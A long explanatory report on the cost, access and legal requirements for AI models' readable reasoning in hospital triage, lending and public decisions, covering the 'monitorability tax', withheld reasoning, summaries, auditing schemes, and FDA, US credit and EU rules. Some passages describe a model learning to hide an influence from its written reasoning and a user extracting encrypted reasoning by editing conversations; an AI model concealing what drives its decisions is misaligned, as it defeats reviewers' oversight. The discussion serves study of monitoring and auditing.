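In the detailed results of *Unpacking the Black Box*, the regulator's simple model reduced the gap by about 3.5 percentage points, to 1.0. The paper's introduction instead says that a simple model reduced it "by only 1.0 percentage points". The detailed results make simple models look much fairer than the introduction suggests, and almost as fair as a complex model with a general explanation. Their main disadvantage was worse prediction. The regulator's simple model had 22% more error than the unrestricted complex one, while the targeted explanation added only about 10%.

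The second test simulated a recession. The researchers took 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down for credit cards and assumed that all of them would default in bad times and none in good times. In bad times, the lender's simple model approved 67.8% of the people who defaulted, compared with 64.8% for the unrestricted complex model and 63.5% for the complex model with a targeted explanation. The direction of these results supports the theory, but the percentages depend on a very artificial recession.

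The study is good evidence against requiring a five-variable formula for credit, but weaker evidence against readable models in general, because an EBM can use far more variables and still show the effect of each as a curve. The regulator in the study also had unusual advantages. It knew exactly how its aims differed from the lender's, had the same data and could insist on precise numbers in the explanation.

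A real regulator may not know what to look for, and a targeted audit would probably find a fault like the asthma rule only if someone already suspected it. A hospital might therefore use targeted audits to check for the faults it suspects and a readable model, if one is accurate enough, to help find the others.

### Paying for longer reasoning

A hospital that needs a language model can't use a five-variable formula instead, but it may be able to choose a smaller model. OpenAI trained models of different sizes, the largest with about a hundred times the initial training computation of the smallest. It ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, which affects how much a model writes before answering. A smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor.

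A larger model does more calculation for each token, so it can do more of the work without writing it down. A smaller model has to spread the same work over more tokens, which gives a reviewer more to read. A user who chooses the smaller model pays for more computation when it runs and may also get slightly worse answers. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax".

If the smaller model costs a quarter as much per token but writes eight times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. If the larger model cost 1p per patient, a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients a year would pay £2,000 instead of £1,000, a small price for a better chance of catching errors. The delay could matter more. At 100 tokens a second, 4,000 tokens take 40 seconds, which is fine for a benefits claim but awkward for a nurse with a minute per patient. OpenAI didn't include delay in its comparison.

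The comparison has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. OpenAI tested the models on mathematics, science and coding problems similar to those used in training, so the loss of ability might be larger in an emergency department. A smaller model matched a larger one only when the larger one reasoned briefly. A hospital that needs the best answers a large model can give after long reasoning may find no smaller substitute.

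Follow-up questions are cheaper for occasional checks because, as OpenAI notes, the user pays for the extra computation only in cases that need a closer look.

Making the inside of a language model readable is far more expensive. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with nearly all the internal connections set to zero so that they could trace the few that remained. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The method is therefore useful for research but too expensive for a model that a hospital could buy.

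### Staff time, expertise and delay

For tables, the main expense of a readable model is often the work of building it. Rudin acknowledges that this can take considerable computation and expert knowledge, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. Someone has to decide, for example, how much accuracy a shorter model is worth. One method makes this choice explicit by minimising

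share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

When λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule corrects more than 1% of cases. A hospital might want a smaller λ for triage than for billing, since 1% of emergency patients is many people.

The newer opaque models need much less work to set up. Figures in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) show that one of them, EXAONE-Tabular, took about a 700th of the training time of a tuned CatBoost model and was more accurate on average. It took about 15 times as long to make predictions, but few hospitals would notice the delay when assessing one patient at a time. So a hospital without data scientists may find an opaque model both cheaper to set up and more accurate than a readable one.

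Once built, a readable model can be cheaper to run. Anyone can use the three-rule arrest model for free, whereas COMPAS requires a paid licence. But companies have little reason to develop such models, because they can't charge for each prediction when customers can do the calculation themselves. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

Reviewers' time will probably cost more than computation. If nurses spend one extra minute reading the reasoning for each of 100,000 patients a year, the hospital needs about 1,670 more hours of their time, roughly one full-time job, which costs £50,000 at £30 an hour. In the earlier example, nurses caught 100 dangerous errors by reading the program's steps, so catching each one would cost about £500, which most hospitals would pay to prevent a dangerous error.

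The extra minute may do more harm through delay. A nurse who takes five minutes per patient can assess 12 an hour, but one who takes six can assess only 10. If 11 patients arrive each hour, the first nurse can keep up and the second falls further behind every hour. Some of the unassessed patients in the queue will be seriously ill. The hospital could hire another nurse, or have nurses read the reasoning only in doubtful cases. For a decision that can wait until tomorrow, such as a benefits claim, the extra minute costs only money.

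### What the public prefers

The people affected by these decisions may not want to give up accuracy for an explanation. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger and colleagues, 2022) found in seven studies with 2,475 participants that people valued interpretability in AI, especially when stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same conditions.

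This is a problem for the view that organisations should demand more explanation as the stakes rise. In serious cases, people cared more about both explanation and accuracy, but they preferred accuracy when the two conflicted. Supporters can still point out that participants were asked to treat accuracy as known. A hospital has only an estimate, and one reason to want an explanation is to find out whether that estimate is wrong.

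Whether people prefer accuracy or explanation also depends on the type of decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose between three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to transplant patients, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

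Jurors who favoured accuracy cited the consequences of a wrong decision and the need to make services more efficient. Those who favoured explanation wanted to help people learn from a decision and improve their chances next time, and to help staff find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to prepare for the next application, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly.

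Thirty-six jurors are too few to measure national opinion, though five days of discussion gave them more time to consider the question than a survey does. Their answers suggest that a hospital could defend an opaque triage model to its patients if the model were clearly more accurate. A benefits agency would find the same choice harder to defend to claimants, who may need to know why they were refused in order to appeal.

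## What customers and auditors can see, and whether it is enough

A hospital may decide that readable reasoning is worth paying for and then find that the developer won't show it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for the reasoning their models write but don't let customers read the full text. The companies behind the leading open-weight models let customers read all of it.

### What each developer shows

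The table shows what customers get when their software sends a request to a model over the internet. It draws on OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking*, documentation from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

| Model | Full stated reasoning | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | No | On request | On request |
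| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | No | On request | Yes |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | On request | Yes |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

The encrypted text lets a model continue from its earlier reasoning as a conversation goes on. The customer's software stores the text and sends it back, but only the developer can decrypt it. Customers can't easily get around this by asking the model to write its reasoning in the answer, because several Claude models may refuse.

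OpenAI's guide dates from June 2026, before GPT-6, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* refers customers of the newer models to it, so the same terms probably apply. Google's terms are less clear for people who use its web console. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says they see "the full thinking process" but later describes what the console shows as a summary. A hospital should ask Google which description is correct.

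Customers can see the most with open-weight models. A hospital that runs one on its own computers can save all the reasoning and examine the activations. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full reasoning from the company's open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't offer full reasoning for the models it hosts.

### Why developers withhold the text

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning mainly to make the model harder to copy. In *distillation*, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how to reach an answer. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation, so Anthropic now checks for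 such edits on its newest models. Anthropic warns that a copied model can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as weapons development. Encryption also protects private information in the reasoning, such as medical records, if a transcript leaks.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as a reason to keep the reasoning text from customers. OpenAI also wants models to reason without being punished for what they write, which it compares to a person's freedom to think privately. Suppose a triage model's reasoning includes a blunt remark about a patient's drinking. If customers could read it, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model not to write such things. The model might then learn to leave out the drinking while still letting it affect the triage category, and reviewers would lose the evidence that it did.

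Critics reply that secrecy means everyone else has to take the developer's word. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that closed auditing inside companies prevents independent checks of their safety claims. Secrecy limits even rival developers. When OpenAI compared the monitorability of its own and outside models in December 2025, it chose outside models that provide their full reasoning. The only Anthropic model it included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic had switched to summaries with Claude 4.

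Although the argument about copying is a good reason not to publish reasoning to everyone, it is a weak reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has made exceptions before. In 2025 it told customers who needed Claude 4's full reasoning "in rare cases" to contact its sales team, and AWS's *Extended thinking* similarly referred Amazon's cloud customers to their account teams. A buyer would have to ask whether Anthropic still makes such exceptions for its current models.

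Anyone can already run Moonshot AI's and DeepSeek's models and read the reasoning, so these companies would protect very little by hiding it from paying customers. Their openness therefore doesn't prove that the other companies could safely do the same.

### What a summary can lose

Suppose the triage model writes two pages of reasoning about a patient with chest pain. It first lists a heart attack as a likely cause, then rejects that diagnosis after processing a family doctor's letter that suggests indigestion. A summary might accurately state that the model considered heart and digestive causes and chose a low-urgency category, but it wouldn't show the nurse that the letter had changed the model's conclusion.

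Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a different model writes them, and it may treat a detail as minor when a nurse would want to check it. It could also introduce mistakes. A hospital that found an error in a summary couldn't tell whether the original model or the summarising model had made it. For earlier Claude models, AWS warned that the summarising model's instructions could change, so summaries of the same reasoning might differ from one month to the next.

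Even a moderate loss of information in a summary could remove the benefit of showing nurses any text. In the earlier example, nurses caught 120 of a model's 400 errors without seeing its reasoning. Suppose the full reasoning reveals 40% of the errors. At the catch rates in that example, nurses who read it would catch 152. If the summary keeps the clues to only three-fifths of those errors, it reveals 24% of the total, and nurses would catch about 107, fewer than they caught with no text.

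Sometimes the model returns no summary. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported a response from the o3 model with 12 empty summaries. Another customer, JD42, reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one summary setting had stopped returning any text. A few complaints can't show how common such faults are. Summaries can also be missing when nothing is wrong. Google warns that simple requests may produce none, and Claude may skip its reasoning on such requests. This could badly affect triage, because requests to categorize straightforward cases may count as simple.

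OpenAI's tests of machine reviewers compared full reasoning with actions and answers alone, so they don't show how much information summaries lose. Young's hint experiment found far more warnings in the full reasoning than in the final answers, but a summary could keep most of those warnings or very few.

A hospital can test whether the summaries mention information that changed the model's answer. It could add a misleading letter from a family doctor to 500 old records, select the cases in which the category changes, and count how many of their summaries mention the letter. The test wouldn't show whether the full reasoning was more informative, but it would show how often the hospital's nurses could expect a warning.

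### What auditors can learn from each level of access

Auditors sometimes get more access than customers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's internals, including its parameters and activations. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its training data and internal test results.

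Casper and colleagues wrote before companies began selling models trained to reason at length. Stated reasoning doesn't fit neatly into their scheme, because the model produces it as text but most outsiders can't read it. It is best treated as a separate level between outputs and internals.

Outputs alone are enough for some important audits. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's model approves men and women at the same rate, and looks at 1,000 applications from each. The model approves 62% of the men and 54% of the women. The standard error of the difference is

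√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

so the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from about 3.7 to 12.3 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation. To check whether the model responds to an applicant's sex or to something that differs between the groups, such as income, the auditor can resubmit each application with only the sex changed. The model's reasoning would add little, and could mislead the auditor by giving a respectable reason for every refusal. But as with the targeted audits in lending, the auditor has to know what to look for.

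Outputs are much less helpful to the patient with chest pain who waited four hours and wants to know why the model ranked them low. The auditor can rerun the record with details removed, but 20 details that could each be present or absent give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a doctor's notes can vary in far more ways than that. The auditor may find that deleting either the letter or a past asthma diagnosis raises the category. That shows what would have changed the decision, but not how the model originally weighed the two.

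The original result may also have been partly chance. If the model gives the low category in only six of ten reruns, another attempt might have put the patient in a higher category. Many developers let customers reduce this variation by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Anthropic's newest models accept only the default temperature.

With the full reasoning from that day, the auditor might find an answer in a minute, for example that the model took the letter as evidence against a heart attack. OpenAI also found that letting machine reviewers reason for longer improved their scores faster when they could see the reasoning of the model under review. But the letter may have mattered even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

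Access to the model's internals could help with that problem. The auditor could suppress the activations that represent the letter's suggestion of indigestion and see whether the category rises. This test would give better evidence of a hidden cause than the text alone, though such methods are still immature.

Training records help explain why a model learned a pattern. If asthma lowered the patient's category, the records might show that asthma patients in the training data had gone straight to intensive care. They could also show whether the training data included the hospital's test cases, which would make the model's test results look too good. They are also the best evidence of whether a developer trained the model's reasoning to look harmless, in which case an auditor should put less trust in harmless-looking text.

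An auditor who saw only the outputs could therefore approve a model as fair on average and still be unable to tell this patient anything reliable. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards would let developers give auditors deeper access without much risk of theft. For example, an auditor could work on the developer's premises so that the model's parameters never leave the building.

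### What a hospital can require by contract

A contract can secure some of this access if the hospital asks before signing. The hospital should start with records, storing as much as it can of what an investigator would need after a failure, including any reasoning summary. It needs to keep them for as long as a patient can complain or sue, even where a law such as the EU's logging duty allows a shorter period. The developer's own records may not last that long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires customers to accept 30-day data retention, but a complaint may arrive a year later.

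The hospital should store the encrypted reasoning too, though this isn't enough on its own. On several new Claude models, the encrypted text works only in the account that created it or a linked one. If an outside auditor loaded the hospital's saved conversation into another account, Anthropic's software would drop the reasoning and continue without it. The contract should require the developer to decrypt the reasoning for a named case and show it to an agreed auditor. The auditor could report the relevant parts to the hospital and the patient without publishing the rest.

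The contract should also fix the model version. OpenAI gives some versions dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and announces shutdown dates for models it plans to withdraw. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the undated name gpt-6-astra as the default version, so a hospital should ask whether the model behind that name can change. The contract has to cover the summarising model too, since changing it could alter what nurses read even if the triage model stayed the same.

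Telling Claude Fable 5.1 to answer without deliberating usually works, but in Anthropic's tests the same instruction didn't stop version 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. If a busy emergency department relied on that instruction to get quick answers, its nurses could wait longer after even a small update like this one.

The hospital therefore needs enough notice to test each new version. It sees 100,000 emergency patients a year, or about 274 a day, so it would take 11 days to collect the 3,000 cases needed to rule out a dangerous error rate above about one in 1,000. It would then need time to follow up those patients and check the categories. Thirty days' notice would be tight, and 90 days would be more realistic.

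A single hospital may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from a large developer, but a national health service buying for hundreds of hospitals has a better chance. A hospital that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't need the developer's agreement for most of this, because it controls which version it uses and can see all of the model's reasoning. It still has no right to the training records, which developers often keep private even when they release the model.

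### Dividing the reasoning among many auditors

A developer might not trust any single auditor with its model's full reasoning. Huang and colleagues propose a scheme, TRUST, for checking the reasoning without showing all of it to anyone. TRUST divides the reasoning into small segments and maps how they depend on one another, from the overall goal at the top to single operations, such as an addition, at the bottom.

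TRUST then sends each segment to computer programs, language models or people, depending on what it contains. A program might check a dose calculation, while a doctor checks a medical judgement. Each auditor sees only the segments assigned to them. Auditors submit scrambled votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy one another. A segment passes if enough auditors approve it, and the whole text passes if the approved segments carry enough weight. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, stores the votes. Auditors earn money for correct votes and can lose it for wrong ones.

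Neither TRUST nor the methods it was tested against were accurate enough for a hospital to rely on. On 200 examples of reasoning with known errors, TRUST judged 72.4% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models. When Huang and colleagues reversed 20% of the votes to imitate dishonest auditors, the figures fell to 63.4% and 61.4%. In another test, TRUST scored 34.1% and one language model alone scored 60.9%, though that model strongly favoured its own reasoning.

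Huang and colleagues also tested the scheme with 15 doctoral students in computer science. TRUST had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people working without it. But the test used just ten grade-school mathematics problems, which are much easier to check than a medical judgement.

TRUST is also slow. Mapping the reasoning takes five steps, and a general-purpose language model can need 30 to 90 seconds for each, so auditors could wait two and a half to seven and a half minutes before they can start checking. That is too long before a triage decision, but not in a later investigation. Auditors may also approve everything without reading it, because 70% to 85% of segments are typically correct. Huang and colleagues suggest planting segments with known errors to catch auditors who do this.

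For high-stakes uses, the most serious problem is that the text is divided among auditors. One auditor can confirm that the patient's blood pressure was normal and another that the patient was alert, but neither can easily notice that the reasoning never mentions the patient's asthma. The experiment by Park and colleagues found that people often miss omissions even when they can read a whole explanation. Checking that each step is correct also doesn't show that the steps produced the answer. TRUST might work for finding wrong calculations in long reasoning, but it is poorly suited to finding the hidden influence behind a low triage category.

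### Audits required by law

Customers who can't negotiate access may get some help from the law. Illinois has become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

A law that requires an audit doesn't automatically let the auditor read a model's reasoning. Access would matter most if a developer's safety plan depended on monitoring that reasoning, because the auditor might then need to read a sample to confirm that the monitor raised an alarm when it should have. But the law is aimed at developers, so its audits are unlikely to cover the reasoning behind one hospital's decision about one patient. To investigate that decision, the hospital would need its own records and a contract that lets an auditor read any reasoning missing from them.

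## What existing rules require in medicine, finance and public decisions

The main US and EU rules on medical software, lending and public decisions require an organisation to give a professional something to review, give reasons to the person affected, or show that the model works, depending on the rule. They don't specifically require a language model's stated reasoning. Several rules can apply to one decision. For example, a bank that refuses a mortgage must give the applicant reasons, and its supervisor may separately ask how the bank tested its model.

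### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the US, software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some of this software. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
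2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion comes close to a legal requirement for inspectable reasoning, but a developer doesn't have to meet it, because a program that fails any of the four can still go on sale as a device. For most moderate-risk devices, the developer has to show the FDA that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The riskiest devices need stronger evidence, usually from clinical studies. In neither case does a doctor have to understand the calculation.

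A developer can therefore often choose between making its software reviewable and having the FDA regulate it as a device. Developers of image-reading software don't have this choice, because a program like the one in the Swedish mammography trial fails the first criterion however well it explains its scores.

The FDA doesn't check an exempt program's accuracy before hospitals start using it. The law relies on the doctor's review instead. That is a lot to expect of doctors, since GPT-4's reasoning steps didn't make radiologists any better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. A hospital that buys an exempt program should still test it.

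### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The hospital's triage program would almost certainly count as a medical device in the US, even if it displayed every step of its reasoning. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It also thinks urgency makes automation bias worse.

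The FDA's examples of devices include an alarm for sepsis and a program that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours.

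The law firm Covington points out that the FDA's 2022 guidance also excluded urgent uses from the exemption, but under the third criterion. The 2026 guidance moves this exclusion to the fourth criterion and still doesn't define "time-critical", so a program that sorts referrals for clinic appointments over the next two weeks might or might not count as time-critical.

The FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 it expected exempt software to offer a list of options, which made little sense when only one treatment was suitable. In guidance issued on 6 January 2026 and replaced with a corrected version on 29 January, the FDA said it won't enforce device rules against a program that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Such a program could, for example, recommend a particular antibiotic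 based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

This is a promise about enforcement, and Covington notes that the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the law. The FDA could therefore withdraw the promise without new legislation. It also hasn't explained how a developer should decide whether only one recommendation is appropriate.

The change may not make doctors more likely to follow bad advice, because GPT-4's ranked lists misled radiologists more often than its single diagnoses did.

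### What the doctor has to see

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the program is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the program should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected.

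One of the FDA's examples of exempt software is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure. It shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a named clinical guideline and notes any expected information missing from the record. A doctor with enough time can compare the record with the guideline and disagree with the program's list.

Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written findings and the patient's record. The developer tells doctors that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the FDA would still regulate the program as a device because doctors can't tell exactly which information it uses or which variables most influenced its advice. They also can't find out whether the developer kept the training and test cases separate, or how the cases varied by ethnicity and breast density.

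The FDA applies these recommendations "regardless of the complexity of the software", but it doesn't require a transparent model in Rudin's sense. A developer may describe its general approach as machine learning, as long as doctors get enough information to understand the basis of the advice.

Stated reasoning could supply part of that information. A language model might write that a patient's dose should be lower because their kidney function is below the limit in a guideline, and a doctor could check the kidney function and the limit. But the developer would still have to provide the model's test results and describe the data. The developer might also struggle to show that the advice rests on "well-understood and accepted sources", as the FDA wants, because a language model learns from a very broad mixture of texts. If the model cited a passage to support its advice, the developer would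 have a better case, although the citation wouldn't prove that the passage determined the advice.

Covington observes that the guidance doesn't discuss AI directly, even though the FDA presented it as focused on AI. Developers of chatbots for doctors therefore can't be sure how the FDA will apply the fourth criterion to an explanation that the model itself wrote.

### Reasons for refusing credit

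US lenders have had to explain refusals since long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

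The reasons a lender gives for its decision must be the main ones. Regulation B's official commentary says they must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

For a points-based model, the commentary accepts more than one way of finding the main reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this made-up example, the two comparisons give different answers:

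| Factor | This applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 28 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 31 |

The applicant's biggest gap relative to people who barely passed is 20 points, for payment history. The biggest gap relative to all applicants is 13 points, for length of credit history. A lender that gave only one reason could truthfully give either. So even with a transparent model, the "main reason" depends partly on which comparison the lender makes.

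An opaque model has no points to compare, so a lender may estimate the reasons for denying credit with a method such as SHAP. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. It also warned that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau said lenders couldn't tick the closest reason on its sample form if that didn't reflect the real reason.

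The bureau withdrew much of its earlier guidance in May 2025, a total of 67 documents, so a lender should check whether both circulars are still in effect before relying on them. The circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which impose the duty to give specific and accurate reasons. An applicant can still object to a false reason even if the bureau has withdrawn the circulars.

Stated reasoning would satisfy this duty only if it gave the real main reasons. Suppose a language model processes an applicant's bank statements and gives irregular income as the reason for a refusal, but payments to a particular shop had more effect on the decision. A letter copied from the model's reasoning would be specific and easy to understand, but wrong. The hint tests suggest that this could happen often enough to worry a lender. A lender could avoid this by using a points-based model to decide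 and a language model only to word the letter, with someone checking that the letter matches the points.

### How US banks manage the risk of their models

Regulation B protects the applicant, while guidance on model risk is meant to protect the bank. The current US guidance calls for much less explanation than Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators in April, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that independent experts challenge a bank's important models and that the bank compare their predictions with what later happens. Less important models need less checking. For a model the bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to list it and watch for changes that would make it more important.

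The guidance mentions interpretability as one of several ways to judge whether a model's design is sound. If a bank can't practically assess a model's theory, it might use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. A bank could therefore rely on an opaque credit model that it had compared thoroughly with alternatives. In urgent cases, it could start using a model before validating it, as long as it paid more attention to the model's limits and considered restricting its use.

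The Federal Reserve expects banks that buy a model to develop an understanding of its design and performance, and to check that it remains accurate, even if they never see its code, data or method. This is less strict than the Emirates' demand for full understanding.

The guidance is not enforceable by itself, and it excludes generative AI. A bank that uses a language model for credit decisions therefore can't use it to determine whether the model's stated reasoning is good enough. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. On the same day, it withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

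The guidance warns that regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a June Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI. The OCC framework for examiners, issued in November, covers credit decisions by generative AI and includes documentation and auditability among its 16 components. A bank should therefore expect to explain its controls, even though no standard specifies how much of the model's reasoning to keep.

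### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will regulate both developers and deployers of *high-risk* systems, but most of the relevant provisions don't apply yet. These systems include AI used to triage emergency patients, assess people's creditworthiness or decide whether they qualify for public benefits.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the records they control for at least six months. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't say they must include the model's stated reasoning. A hospital that saved the inputs, outputs and model version might comply without knowing why the model produced a particular output.

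Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" seems to allow systems that offer little explanation of individual outputs, although deployers must still be able to interpret those outputs.

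Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Stated reasoning might help a nurse oversee a triage program, but it wouldn't be enough if the nurse had no time to read it or no authority to disagree.

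The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July. It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as credit and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI the Act covers because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A triage program could belong to both groups, so its developer would need legal advice on which date applies.

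Developers of medical devices may end up with fewer duties as well as more time. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must identify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, or better. It can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including the ones on logging, transparency and oversight.

Systems already in use get a further exemption. If a bank starts using a credit model before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives banks a reason to introduce models early and then avoid redesigning them. The exemption will probably be less useful for language models, because developers replace them often. It is temporary for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

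If a hospital sets up a general-purpose chatbot to do triage, the Act may treat the hospital as the system's *provider*, its term for a developer, and give it a developer's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider would then have to share technical documentation, tell the hospital about known failures and give it targeted access for testing. This could give the hospital some of the information that developers usually withhold. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

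A company that builds a triage product on someone else's model gets a similar right. The company and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The Act doesn't list the model's stated reasoning among these, so the company would have to argue that it can't comply without that reasoning.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over an AI system when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model. It can order the company to give it access to the system, explain the system, and keep relevant data. But these powers don't cover AI in medical devices or many of the systems that banks provide, which other authorities supervise.

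### A right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives rights to people affected by decisions that deployers base on a high-risk system's output. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

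This right covers decisions in which a person took part, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But the bank doesn't have to explain how the model calculated its result. It might explain that its AI gave the applicant a score of 540, that staff normally refuse anyone below 580, and that high debts were the main problem. The model's stated reasoning alone wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show the applicant how staff used the score.

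It isn't clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Union postponed other provisions but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain. The courts may have to settle this. In the meantime, people refused credit have a better established right under data protection law.

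### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that the customer couldn't afford it. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, but Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving details that it regarded as trade secrets.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain decisions about them entirely by automated means. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this right entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result.

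The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company could tell a customer that it would have approved them if they had made two fewer late payments.

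This kind of explanation is unusually easy to check. An auditor can remove the two late payments, run the model again and see whether the result changes, without looking inside the model. With a language model, the auditor might need to repeat the test several times. The explanation would be true and useful to the customer, but incomplete, because other changes might also have led to approval.

Two pages of stated reasoning would probably be too long to satisfy the ruling. A short summary might be clear enough, but it would also have to describe the procedure the company actually applied. A plausible summary that left out the decisive factor would not meet that requirement, though the omission might go unnoticed.

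The court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that wants to protect information must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The authority or court can see the information even if the customer can't, which would have helped the Houston teachers.

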